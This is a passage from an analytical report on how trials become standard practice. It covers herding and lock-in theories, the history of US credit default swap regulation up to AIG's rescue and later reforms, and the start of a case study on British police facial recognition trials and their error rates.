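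Cascades also depend on how much each decision reveals. *On the Robustness of Herds* (Chari and Kehoe, 2002) discusses the criticism that cascades disappear if investors can choose how much to invest, instead of all or nothing, because an investor with doubts would put in a little less and others would notice. Chari and Kehoe argue that herds can still form once investors also choose when to invest. The criticism still suggests that publishing how much each member of a pilot uses the technology, and not just who joined, would show who has doubts.

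### Failing in company

A manager may approve a technology despite good evidence against it. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers sometimes ignore what they know and copy other managers to protect their own reputations. Employers cannot observe ability directly, so they judge it from decisions and results. In the model, able managers tend to receive the same accurate information, while poor managers' information is random, so agreeing with another manager is a sign of ability. If both turn out to be wrong, they "share the blame", as Moreno de Barreda (2011) puts it in *Reputational Herding*.

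Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, found that herding doesn't require this assumption about able managers, except in a special case. It is enough that employers judge managers by whether their decisions proved right.

Suppose a new technology has a 60% chance of success before anyone investigates it, and each manager's private assessment is right 70% of the time. One manager invests, and a second manager, at a rival company, infers that the first assessment was favourable. The second manager's own assessment is unfavourable, so the two cancel out and the chance of success is back at 60%. If success would earn the second company £1 million and failure would cost it £2 million, investing would lose £200,000 on average (0.6 × £1 million − 0.4 × £2 million), and the owners would want the second manager to refuse. But investing gives that manager a 60% chance of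 looking right, compared with 40% for refusing, so a manager who cares only about reputation copies the first. Without the first manager's example, the unfavourable assessment would have put the chance of success at 39%, and the second manager would have refused.

This manager doesn't consider the size of the loss, so reputational herding is especially worrying where there is a tail risk. A technology that works well in 99 years out of 100 and ruins the company in the other is nearly always a good choice for the manager's career. The model probably exaggerates the problem, because real managers also care about other things, such as their shares in the company, and a large enough disaster can end a career even when rivals suffer it too. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that financial analysts tend to make similar forecasting errors, as the theory predicts, but analysts who read the same reports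 could do so even if they had no fear for their reputations.

### What a field comes to expect

Sociologists have a broader explanation. In an essay first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, asked why organisations in the same field grow more alike even as the people running them try to change them. They described three processes:

- *Coercive* imitation comes from pressure by the state or by organisations on which others depend. A large bank might require its software suppliers to scan their code with an AI model.
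- *Mimetic* imitation is a response to uncertainty. An organisation that cannot tell what works copies one that seems successful.
- *Normative* imitation comes from the professions. Security managers who took the same courses and go to the same conferences will often recommend the same tools, whichever company employs them.

Mimetic imitation overlaps with cascades and reputational herding, and the three would be hard to separate in practice. The coercive and normative forms add an explanation of how a common practice becomes a norm. Increasing returns can lead nearly every firm to use a technology without anyone criticising a firm that does not. But if customers and auditors start asking about the technology, a firm without it has to justify not using it, even if its own tests were unfavourable.

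Almost any growth in similarity between organizations fits one of the theory's three processes, so the theory explains little unless researchers say beforehand which one they expect. DiMaggio and Powell do offer hypotheses of this kind, linking imitation to dependence on others for resources, unclear goals, uncertain technology and the influence of professions. If dependence matters, a small supplier with one large customer should adopt that customer's tools sooner than an equally well-informed supplier with many customers.

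### Is harmful lock-in rare?

All four causes can spread a bad technology, but that doesn't mean they often do. The usual example of harmful lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop his machine's typebars from jamming. Employers bought QWERTY machines, typists learned on them, and other manufacturers followed. The Dvorak keyboard of 1932 was "reported to be 35% faster", but when Arthur wrote, only three of 45 countries with a Roman alphabet (Belgium, Portugal and Turkey) had a standard alternative to QWERTY. IIASA, the research institute that issued his paper, similarly claims that VHS video recorders beat Betamax even though Betamax was technologically better.

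The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the evidence for the Dvorak layout's superiority relied heavily on a poorly controlled wartime US Navy study, in which August Dvorak himself seems to have been involved. In a 1956 test for the US government, typists who retrained on Dvorak did no better than typists who got extra practice on QWERTY. QWERTY had also faced plenty of competition in its early years, including in public typing contests. VHS video tapes could record for longer than Betamax tapes, which mattered to people who wanted to tape a whole film.

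*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) separates three situations that people call lock-in. In the first, history determined the choice, but an alternative would have been no better. In the second, people regret the choice now but could not have known better when they made it. In the third, people passed over a better option that they knew about and could feasibly have chosen. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third as a real market failure, and they found hardly any convincing examples. They also thought such failures unlikely to persist, because the owner of a better technology can profit by helping customers switch.

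One reply from defenders of the idea is that history can matter without producing a bad result. Goldstein and colleagues recount that the economic historian Paul David, who made QWERTY famous in 1985, warned against taking Arthur's term "lock-in" too literally. The reply is reasonable, but it concedes the point about harm.

Another reply is that harmful lock-in could be fairly common and still be hard to demonstrate. If technologies improve through use, no one finds out how good the losing one could have become. Arthur's example is the steam car, which lost to petrol around 1900. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam engine could weigh about as much as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. But the same lack of evidence makes it just as hard to show that steam would have been better.

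A third reply is that the standard of proof is too strict. If stopping a practice would cost more than the harm it does (*R* greater than *d* × *T*), keeping it is sensible today, and Liebowitz and Margolis would see no market failure. Society still suffers harm that a better choice at the start would have avoided. Whether anyone could have made that choice depends on what people knew then or could have learned with little effort.

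Copying matters more than the dispute over the QWERTY keyboard suggests. When firms adopt a technology because others have, they produce less evidence about it and can later say truthfully that nobody knew of the danger. Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about QWERTY itself. The keyboard shows that a standard can last well over a century, but it is poor evidence that the standard did much harm.

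### Copying, or a common need?

Organisations may also adopt the same technology at the same time without copying anyone, because they face the same danger. After a new kind of attack appears, for example, many banks may buy the same defence within days. Banks that sought access to Mythos Preview after JPMorganChase got it could have been copying a rival or worrying about the same attackers. A graph of adoption over time could look the same in both cases.

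The explanations do predict different things about who adopts, and about what happens when the news is bad:

| Reason for adopting | What would point to it | Likely effect of credible bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing returns | Late adopters benefit more than early ones did, and similar regions settle on different technologies | Little, once the lead is large |
| Information cascade | Organisations adopt in spite of their own unfavourable tests | Adoption can reverse quickly |
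| Reputational herding | Managers whose records outsiders compare are the likeliest to copy | Little, until respected rivals start to leave |
| Institutional imitation | Adoption follows the demands of customers, authorities or professions | Little, until those demands change |
| A common need | Organisations that cannot observe each other adopt at the same time | Each reconsiders its own case |

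Researchers learn most about copying by comparing firms that knew about a pilot with similar firms that did not. If the firms that knew adopted the technology no sooner, copying explains little. If they adopted it much sooner, the pilot probably had some influence, although it may have given them useful information about a need they already had.

Knowing what people believed before they acted also helps show whether they used their own evidence. *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Kariv, 2004) reports an experiment that asked participants for their beliefs as well as their choices. People who all make the same choice may still be weighing their own evidence, and a strong enough contrary signal would change their minds. In a cascade, they ignore that evidence. Companies could create a similar record by writing down their assessment of a technology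 before they learn what their rivals decided. Without such records, an outsider who sees 200 organisations using the same model cannot tell whether all of them judged it safe or only two did.

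## How does a regulator's approval make a trial standard? The case of credit derivatives

Firms can copy one another's practices, and later drop them, without official approval. But approval can make a practice harder to drop by tying money or legal protection to it, which firms lose if they stop. Between 1993 and 2000, US officials tied both to credit derivatives. In 2008, some of these contracts helped bring down one of the world's largest insurers.

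### How a credit default swap works

The most common credit derivative is the *credit default swap*. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if a named borrower defaults. Suppose a bank has lent a company $10 million and pays an insurer 1% a year, or $100,000, to protect the loan for five years. If the company defaults and its debt is then worth 40 cents on the dollar, the insurer pays the missing $6 million. If the company does not default, the insurer keeps the $500,000 in fees. The loan stays on the bank's books, so the bank can reduce its risk without upsetting its customer.

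It is easy to sell this protection too cheaply. If the true chance of default is 2% a year, the insurer will pay out $120,000 a year on average for a fee of $100,000. But there is a 90% chance that five years will pass without a default, and all that time the swap will look like a reliable source of profit. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, saw this problem early. Its bulletin to bankers, *Credit Derivatives* (1996), warned that sellers would probably pay out rarely but that the payments could be large. It added that there was no historical data on defaults or on how often they happen together.

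The buyer still loses money if both the borrower and the seller fail, so the OCC advised banks to buy protection from sellers whose finances were not closely tied to the borrower's.

### BISTRO and the capital rule

Corporate credit default swaps first appeared in 1994, according to *Credit Derivatives and Mortgage-Related Credit Derivatives* (2010), a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the 2008 crisis. In 1997 the bank JPMorgan began to use them on whole portfolios of corporate loans, in a scheme called BISTRO (Broad Index Secured Trust Offering). Euromoney's *How the structured credit revolution started* reports that the bank did two such deals that year, of about $10 billion each. BISTRO was a pilot only in a loose sense, because the bank mainly wanted to free up capital, not to find out whether banks in general should do the same.

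A BISTRO deal had four parts:

1. The bank chose a portfolio of loans and bought protection on it from a shell company created for the purpose.
2. The shell company sold notes to investors, for a small fraction of the portfolio's value, and put the money into US government bonds.
3. If borrowers defaulted, the bank could claim the bonds, and the investors lost that much of their money.
4. Any losses too large for the notes to cover fell on whoever held the remaining risk, known as the *super-senior* layer.

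In an example from the staff report, the bank bore the first 1.5% of losses, investors bore losses between 1.5% and 7%, and the super-senior holder bore the rest. On a $10 billion portfolio, the bank would lose the first $150 million and the investors the next $550 million. The holder of the $9.3 billion super-senior layer would lose money only if total losses passed $700 million, which seemed almost impossible for a varied set of loans to sound companies. JPMorgan held this layer itself in the earliest deals, and the insurance group AIG agreed to take it on in one BISTRO trade.

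The attraction for banks was a lower capital requirement. Regulators made banks fund part of their lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The requirement was 8% of any corporate loan, however strong the borrower. In guidance issued jointly with the Federal Reserve, the OCC (1999) accepted that 8% could be more than a very safe loan needed, and described a deal in which a bank with a $5 billion portfolio buys protection backed by $400 million of notes. The bank's capital requirement depends on how regulators classify the other $4.6 billion:

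| Treatment | Calculation | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 8% of $5 billion | $400 million |
| Deal, with the $4.6 billion treated as ordinary loans | 8% of $4.6 billion | $368 million |
| Deal, with the $4.6 billion given a 20% risk weight | 8% of 20% of $4.6 billion | $74 million |

Investors take the same risk in both deals. Selling the notes reduces the requirement by only $32 million, and the regulators' decision about the remaining risk reduces it by another $294 million.

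### What an official act can change

Capital relief is one of five ways in which an official act can entrench a practice.

- *Capital relief* pays firms to adopt. A bank that uses the freed capital to make new loans would have to raise it again if the relief ended, so the relief also adds to the reversal cost.
- *Legal certainty* assures firms that courts will enforce their contracts. They then sign more of them, and any later doubt about the law threatens a larger sum.
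- *Supervisory guidance* tells bank managers and government examiners what competent use looks like. A manager who follows it has a defence if something goes wrong.
- *Exemption* from rules makes a practice cheaper. It may also remove the duty to report, so officials never receive the evidence that might persuade them to end the exemption.
- The *signal* of approval reassures people who have not studied the risk, because they assume that the regulator has. Informal advice works mainly in this way, as when officials urged banks to test Mythos Preview in 2026.

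A credible warning can undo a signal, just as it can break a cascade, but the other four last until somebody changes a rule.

### From exemption to statute

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are standard contracts to trade something at a later date. US law required futures to trade on an exchange. Swaps were private contracts that resembled futures, so a court might have found them illegal. According to the CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), the agency promised in 1989 not to regulate swaps that met certain conditions, and in January 1993 it formally exempted them from most of the law, backdating the exemption to 1974. Its rules against fraud and manipulation still applied.

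The conditions were meant to keep swaps distinct from futures. Under the 1993 exemption, the parties had to be institutions or wealthy individuals, and their contracts could not be fully standardised. The 1989 policy went further and protected only swaps that had no clearing organisation or margin system. A clearing organisation stands between buyer and seller and pays if either fails, and *margin* is the collateral that each side hands over in advance. Swaps therefore gained legal protection by doing without two of the futures market's main safeguards, which governments spent years adding after 2008. The CFTC set these conditions before corporate credit default swaps existed.

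Guidance on credit derivatives followed in 1996, a year before BISTRO. The OCC issued its bulletin on 12 August. Three days later the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued *Supervisory Guidance for Credit Derivatives* (Ketcha, 1996), a memorandum by its supervision director. It described the two sides of a swap as "beneficiary" and "guarantor", which fitted a new product into a familiar category. The Federal Reserve issued a letter with the same title that year. Few banks besides dealers used credit derivatives at the time, though many were considering them. The OCC called the products "new and largely untested" and told banks to assess them thoroughly first. But it also said that managing the risk and return of a portfolio was "an appropriate use of these products", so bankers could have cited the bulletin to support either caution or use.

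By 1998 the swaps market was far larger, and the CFTC, chaired by Brooksley Born, asked whether the 1993 exemption still suited that market. Its concept release invited comments on subjects including clearing, capital, record-keeping and reporting, and cited a government count of 360 substantial losses by users of derivatives. The CFTC insisted that it had no result in mind, that existing exemptions remained in force and that any new restrictions would apply only to future contracts.

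The reaction was still hostile. On 7 May, the day the CFTC issued the release, the Treasury Department (1998) expressed "grave concerns about this action and its possible consequences" and said it was prepared to seek legislation. The Treasury then drafted a bill. In July, Born told a Senate committee that the bill would prevent her agency from acting (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998). The Securities Industry Association, the securities firms' trade body, also opposed the CFTC in *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998).

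The Treasury's fear was reasonable. If the release had led a court to decide that swaps were illegal futures, anyone losing money on a swap would have had a reason to refuse to pay. The CFTC's promise to leave existing contracts alone reduced this danger but could not bind a court. Still, only five years after granting the exemption, the regulator could hardly ask about it because so many contracts relied on it. The exemption was already becoming entrenched, regardless of whether it was wise.

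In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. The chairmen of the two agriculture committees in Congress, which oversaw the CFTC, asked the President's Working Group on Financial Markets to study swaps. The group consisted of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission. One of the chairmen later said at a U.S. Senate hearing that they made the request after the turmoil in the markets and signs that the CFTC might regulate swaps on its own.

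Three official acts followed within two weeks in November 1999. On 9 November, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999) unanimously recommended that Congress exclude most swaps between sophisticated parties from the CFTC's governing law. The group's members, who now included Born's successor, argued that legal uncertainty could discourage innovation and push trading abroad. Banking regulators and industry officials had made the same argument against Born, as American Banker's *Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone* recounts. The group also wanted to remove legal obstacles to clearing because it expected clearing to reduce risk to the financial system. It accepted that some unregulated activities might need regulation later.

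The figures in that report suggest that officials were thinking mainly about other kinds of swap. At the end of 1998, contracts worth $80 trillion were outstanding, 72% of them on interest rates and 26% on currencies. The breakdown doesn't mention credit derivatives. In a typical interest-rate swap, money changes hands at regular intervals, so the parties soon find out if they have misjudged something. The seller of a credit default swap may pay nothing for years and then owe a very large sum. Years of mostly smooth trading in interest-rate swaps were therefore poor evidence about credit default swaps, but the same exclusion would cover both.

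On 15 November, the OCC and the Federal Reserve published the guidance that offered a 20% risk weight under strict conditions. Banks had to carry out rigorous stress tests and show that they had passed on virtually all of the credit risk, and a rating agency had to give the safest notes its top grade. Officials would examine each deal separately. Even so, according to the crisis commission's staff, later BISTRO deals left banks holding the super-senior layer, the largest part of the risk, without protection once regulators no longer required them to pass it on.

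The CFTC then withdrew its questions on 23 November in its *Concept Release Concerning Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1999). Congress followed the Working Group's general approach in a law passed in December 2000, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* explains. The law also stopped state insurance regulators from treating credit default swaps as insurance. The CFTC could have amended the 1993 exemption itself, but only Congress could repeal a statute, so the law made the existing arrangement harder to reverse, even for people who had never used it.

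### How much did approval matter?

The market grew enormously after the new law. Because credit derivatives were private contracts that nobody had to report, the early figures come from voluntary surveys by the British Bankers' Association and by ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, began collecting its own figures in 2004. The crisis commission's staff compiled many of these figures. GlobalCapital's *Credit Notionals Falls 12% At Half-Year* gives ISDA's figures for the peak, and the latest figures come from ISDA's *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026).

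| Date | Bankers' Association | ISDA | BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $0.18 trillion | | |
| 2001 | | $0.63 trillion | |
| 2006 | over $20 trillion | over $34 trillion | |
| June 2007 | | $45 trillion | $43 trillion |
| December 2007 | | $62 trillion | $58 trillion |
| June 2008 | | $55 trillion | |
| December 2025 | | | $11 trillion |

These are *notional* amounts, meaning the face value of the debt that the swaps protect. They are much larger than the money at risk, partly because when a dealer sells protection and then buys the same protection from someone else, both swaps count toward the total. In 2006 the two surveys differed by about $14 trillion, so officials did not know the size of the market they had exempted.

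The market more than tripled between 1997 and 2001, then grew nearly a hundredfold by the end of 2007. This growth is hard to attribute to the law of December 2000 because several other things changed at about the same time. ISDA published standard definitions in 1999 and revised them in 2003, which made contracts easier to trade. Dealers launched the first indices of swaps in 2001. Hedge funds rose from 3% of buyers in 2000 to 28% by 2006. Standard contracts and extra traders bring increasing returns, which could explain much of the growth even without the law. To separate the causes, we would need a similar country that refused to exempt swaps, which would be hard to find because trading moves so easily between London and New York.

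A more recent episode provides better evidence for the effect of capital relief. Banks still do deals much like BISTRO, now called synthetic risk transfers, and for years European and British banks did most of them. In September 2023 the Federal Reserve clarified which notes would earn capital relief in the United States. *Credit derivatives house of the year*, an article in the trade magazine Risk, credits this clarification with giving the US market a "jump-start", and JPMorgan completed a large deal that December. The technique was decades old and well known, so a sudden increase after the guidance is difficult to explain as the spread of a new idea. However, higher capital requirements could also have encouraged banks to do such deals at the same time.

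Official approval seems to have mattered most for the form the market took. Without approval, banks might well have still traded a great deal of credit risk, but they would have had less reason to keep the super-senior risk while holding so little capital against it, and the CFTC might have required clearing or reporting ten years earlier.

### From company loans to mortgages

Most of the damage came from credit derivatives that hardly existed when officials made these decisions. BISTRO and the 1999 capital guidance concerned loans to companies. Around 2005, dealers adapted the same contracts to bonds backed by American home loans, many of which had gone to borrowers with poor credit records. The bonds went into *collateralised debt obligations* (CDOs), which divide a pool of debt into layers as BISTRO did. A *synthetic* CDO holds swaps on the bonds, so nobody has to buy the bonds.

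ISDA issued a standard contract for swaps on mortgage bonds in June 2005. Until then, managers had typically taken about nine months to assemble a CDO holding $300 million to $400 million of the riskier mortgage bonds. With swaps, they could put together $1 billion to $2 billion in three to five weeks. Sales of CDOs made partly or wholly of such swaps rose from $10 billion in 2004 to $117 billion in 2006.

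The super-senior layer had seemed safe because few borrowers would default at once, but that assumption was much weaker for mortgages than for loans to companies in different industries. Suppose a pool contains 100 equal loans, each with a 2% chance of default in a given year, and half the money is lost on every default. The super-senior layer loses money only if the pool loses more than 7%, which requires at least 15 defaults. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is less than one in 100 million. But suppose house prices crash in one year out of 20, raising every borrower's chance of default to 30%, and the chance in other years is about 0.5%. The average is still about 2%, but in a crash about 30 borrowers default and the pool loses 15%, so the super-senior layer suffers losses about once in 20 years.

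In its final report, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that defaults rose together across the country, although the models had assumed that good loans in one region would offset bad ones in another. The largest losses fell on firms such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and AIG, which had kept or insured the layers they believed to be safest. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that a highly rated holding worth billions of dollars would not have drawn his attention. He was relying on a rating agency's judgment, not a regulator's, but the 1999 capital guidance had relied on such ratings too.

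The law exempted swaps as a class, so the exemption automatically covered new swaps on risky mortgages, even though no official document from 1993 to 2000 recommended them. Nobody had to defend these contracts before a regulator. If the approval had named the kind of loan, or expired after a few years, someone would have had to consider whether experience with company loans applied to mortgages.

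### AIG

AIG had sold credit default swaps through AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary based in London. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011), an account of the crisis commission's findings, the subsidiary had a $2.7 trillion derivatives portfolio, including over $500 billion in credit default swaps. Most of the harm came from less than a sixth of these swaps, the $78 billion that protected CDOs containing mortgage bonds and other debt.

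The harm could occur without defaults in the CDOs. Buyers had initially accepted AIG's promises without collateral because of its excellent credit rating, but many contracts required it to provide collateral if the protected securities lost value or its own rating fell. Goldman Sachs made the first large demand in July 2007. By August 2008, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission recounts, advisers were worried that a downgrade would bring further demands, which would have required more cash just when AIG found it hardest to borrow.

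Besides its problems with credit default swaps, AIG had lost heavily in a separate business of lending out securities. One adviser listed this first among six concerns that August. The government stepped in the following month. Its support peaked at about $182.3 billion in commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* (2017). This was the amount made available, not the final cost to taxpayers.

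By the end, AIG was the kind of seller the OCC had warned about in 1996. Banks had bought protection against a fall in the US mortgage market from a company that the same fall could ruin.

### Was the exemption to blame?

The crisis commission concluded in January 2011 that the crisis was avoidable. It found that deregulation had opened gaps in the oversight of derivatives and that synthetic securities had magnified the losses. Insurance Journal (2011) reported the commission's finding that AIG would have had to keep adequate capital reserves if states had been free to regulate its swaps as insurance. This is a plausible explanation of how the 2000 law contributed to the crisis, although it assumes that state regulators would have used the power well.

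The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission argued that regulators had "ample power in many arenas" and chose not to use it, for example by failing to set sensible standards for mortgage lending. It also found that supervisors recognised early that CDOs and credit default swaps could concentrate risk, but reacted weakly. There were good warnings well before the losses, which counts against the view that evidence of harm simply arrived too late. The CFTC's questions in 1998 had covered several of the right subjects, though the agency cited only losses suffered by users of derivatives and did not predict AIG's collapse.

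All four Republican members of the commission dissented. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey* (Hennessey, 2011), which two colleagues joined, rejected single-cause explanations of the crisis, including those that blamed unregulated derivatives. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported that the fourth, Peter Wallison, mainly blamed housing policy and argued that the commission had found no evidence that credit default swaps contributed significantly. Kohlhagen (2010) had told the commission that the swaps had "absolutely no role whatsoever" in causing the crisis.

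The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a more detailed case. Bear Stearns, Countrywide, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Lehman Brothers all failed or needed rescuing before AIG did, although Lehman failed only a day earlier. Losses on synthetic mortgage CDOs were small compared with losses that had nothing to do with derivatives. When Lehman defaulted, the settlement of credit default swaps on its debt did not disrupt the markets. This settlement is good evidence in favor of ordinary corporate swaps, which paid out as intended under severe stress.

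These arguments rebut the claim that derivatives caused the crisis, but they are weaker against the narrower claim that derivatives let one company take on more mortgage risk than it could bear. Kohlhagen's "absolutely no role" may be right about how the crisis began, but AIG's collateral calls make it hard to accept that swaps did nothing to worsen it.

Credit derivatives also have benefits. A bank with too many loans to one industry can reduce its exposure without selling the loans, and an investor can take on that exposure without opening a branch. The Treasury Department argued in *President's Working Group on Financial Markets Releases Over-the-Counter Derivatives Report* that a sound market in swaps would help to lower borrowing costs. But some of the demand came from the capital rules. Because safe and risky loans required the same 8% capital, banks could profit by designing deals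 around the rule, even when those deals transferred little risk.

It is therefore reasonable to blame regulation, including the decisions of 1993 to 2000, rather than the instrument. This suggests that the harmful practice that became entrenched was trading without margin, clearing or reporting, and that a remedy could leave the swaps themselves alone.

### Failed reversal or successful repair?

Governments chose such a remedy. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required standard swaps to go through clearing houses and created regulated platforms for trading them, according to Tradeweb's *National Archives Opens Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Records*. Later rules made large users exchange margin on swaps that clearing houses do not handle. If AIG had been required to put up just 5% in advance on its $78 billion of CDO swaps, it would have needed $3.9 billion while the business still looked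 almost risk-free. It might have sold much less protection, or at least charged more for it.

The European Union went further with one kind of swap. Since November 2012 it has banned investors from buying credit default swaps on an EU government's debt unless they own that debt or want to protect something else whose value depends on it. The ban is narrow, but it outlawed a common use of an established product.

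According to the BIS, the notional value of credit default swaps was 81% lower at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2007. Their use fell by less than this, because dealers also cancelled huge numbers of contracts that offset one another. ISDA reports that clearing houses held 70.2% of the notional amount, but this counts some cleared trades twice, so it puts the minimum share at 54%. Before the crisis the share was practically zero, even though the Working Group had wanted in 1999 to make clearing easier. Permission had little effect until after the crisis, when clearing became a legal requirement.

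Business is growing again under the stricter rules. The notional amount rose by 21.7% in 2025, though part of the rise reflects a weaker dollar and more dealers reporting. According to ISDA's *SwapsInfo First Half of 2026 and the Second Quarter of 2026 Review* (2026), trading in swaps on indices rose by 18.5% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, while trading in swaps on single companies fell. Regulation evidently did not destroy the market, as some opponents of the CFTC had feared in 1998 that it would, but it may have been easier to impose after a disaster than it would have been then.

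By contrast, sales of CDOs backed by mortgage bonds and similar debt fell from $217 billion in 2006 to almost nothing in 2008, before any reform, because investors no longer wanted them. An established practice can evidently disappear within two years if its users lose confidence in it. Stopping that way did enormous harm, much of it to people who had never bought a CDO.

Overall, this looks more like late reform than a failed attempt at reversal. Congress imposed broad new rules on swaps within ten years of exempting them, so the exemption was reversible. The survival of credit default swaps doesn't show that they are impossible to abolish, since Congress never seriously tried. The main problem was the delay. In 1998 the CFTC could have applied new rules to future contracts while credit derivatives were still a tiny part of the swaps market. By 2010 the same kind of reform had to cover a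 market worth tens of trillions of dollars, and it came after the losses it might have reduced.

The reforms also have weaknesses. Clearing houses now guarantee most credit default swaps, so the failure of one would affect many firms at once. The government has also withdrawn some of the added supervision. It placed AIG under enhanced supervision by the Federal Reserve in July 2013 and released it in September 2017.

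The capital-relief deals have changed less than the rest. In the survey that Risk's article cites, investors had sold protection worth more than €18 billion on €207 billion of loans in a year, or about 9%, compared with 8% in the OCC's 1999 example. JPMorgan's December 2023 deal covered $20 billion of loans, and hedge funds and other investors were supposed to bear any losses. But Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan's Risk Swap Ends Up at Familiar Place* (2024) reported that some of these investors had borrowed from other banks to pay for their share. If they failed, those banks would bear part of the loss, so the deal had moved less risk out of the banking system than it appeared to.

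## Do poor trial results stop adoption? The case of police facial recognition

Credit derivatives looked profitable from the start, which gave other banks a reason to copy them, but police facial recognition in Britain spread despite poor early results. Most alerts in the first trials identified the wrong person, and in 2020 a court ruled that one force had used the technology unlawfully. British police now scan millions of faces a year, which suggests that a pilot can become a norm without early, visible success.

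### Why a low error rate can produce mostly wrong alerts

Facial recognition software measures a face, turns the measurements into numbers and compares them with the numbers for stored photographs. Each comparison produces a similarity score, as the Court of Appeal explains in *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The software reports a match when the score passes a threshold, which the police can usually set. Lowering the threshold means the software misses fewer wanted people but produces more false alerts.

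*Live* facial recognition scans the face of everyone who passes a camera and compares it with a *watchlist*, photographs of people the police want to find. An officer checks each match before the police stop anyone, and the system deletes faces that don't match. *Retrospective* facial recognition starts from a picture the police already have, such as a still from a shop's camera, and searches a much larger store of photographs, often of people who have been arrested.

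Almost no one who walks past a live camera is on the watchlist, so even a tiny rate of false matches applies to a great many people. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, tested the software used by London's Metropolitan Police (the Met). According to Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met*, at a threshold of 0.6 the software recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist and wrongly matched 0.017% of those who were not.

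Suppose 100,000 people walk past and 20 of them are on the list. At those rates the police can expect about 18 correct alerts and 17 false ones, so nearly half the alerts are wrong. If only two of the 100,000 are on the list, there are still 17 false alerts and only about two correct ones.

The table below applies the error rates from different periods to the same crowd, which includes 20 wanted people. Nobody can count the wanted people whom the cameras missed in live operations, so the bottom row uses the laboratory's 89%.

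| Source of the error rates | Wanted people found | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met's estimate from its early trials (70% found, 0.1% false) | 14 | 100 | 88% |
| Laboratory test at 0.6 (89% found, 0.017% false) | 18 | 17 | 49% |
| Met operations, 2024–25 (89% assumed, 0.0003% false) | 18 | 0.3 | 2% |

### The London trials

The Met ran ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019, all during real police operations. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, describe the last six. The two University of Essex academics watched these trials from beginning to end, sat in the control rooms, attended briefings and read the force's legal documents. The software produced 42 alerts that they could analyse:

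- Officers compared the pictures and dismissed 16 alerts as not credible.
- They tried to stop the other 26 people, and lost four of them in the crowd.
- They stopped 22 people. Identity checks showed that 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

The press described the system as "81 per cent inaccurate", as the trade journalist Tony Thompson (2019) put it in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. That goes slightly too far, because nobody checked the identities of the 20 people whom officers dismissed or lost. Among the 22 people they did check, the error rate was 64%, even though a trained officer had already looked at each of those alerts and believed it. Human review was therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

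Fussey and Murray objected even more to the design of the trials. The Met had planned how to measure technical accuracy, but Fussey and Murray could find no clear plan for testing whether the technology was useful to the police. A trial in Berlin had used volunteers, but it was unclear whether the Met had considered doing the same. Because the trials were also police operations, an officer could see a person who avoided the cameras as suspicious when that person was only declining to take part in research. Some of the data was out of date, and the cameras flagged people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful.

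The Met declined to reply to a draft of the study, then attacked its findings when they came out. For its own evaluation, published in early 2020, the Met put police staff on a watchlist and had them walk past the cameras. It estimated that the system would recognise about 70% of people on the watchlist and give a false alert for about one passer-by in 1,000.

The Met's false alert rate of one in 1,000 and the Essex researchers' count of 14 wrong stops out of 22 can both be true. The Met divided false alerts by everybody who walked past, while the Essex researchers looked only at people who had set off an alert. The Met's figure helps to estimate how likely an ordinary shopper is to be wrongly flagged, but an officer deciding whether to trust an alert needs the Essex figure.

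In January 2020 the Metropolitan Police announced that it would start using live facial recognition in ordinary operations. By then it had a fair idea of how well the software recognised faces, but it knew much less about whether the arrests were worth the officers' time, or how many of the people arrested it would have caught without the software.

### South Wales and the Bridges ruling

South Wales Police led the national testing of facial recognition, funded by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The force held its first big trial at the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff. Of the system's 2,470 possible matches, 2,297 were wrong, according to *A facial recognition program used by British police*. The force defended its decision to hold the trial by pointing to arrests and convictions (Hudson, 2018, *Facial recognition proves 'more than a match'*).

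Researchers at Cardiff University evaluated more than a year of these deployments. Even after software improvements, the confirmed match rates were only 26% and 22%, compared with 76% in a small field trial, according to Biometric Update's *South Wales Police facial recognition system accuracy improving but in-the-wild results lag*. Crowds, hats, glasses and fast walkers made matching harder. Cardiff University's *Evaluating the Use of Automated Facial Recognition Technology in Major Policing Operations* (2018) nevertheless concluded that the technology could find suspects whom officers would probably have missed, but required considerable investment.

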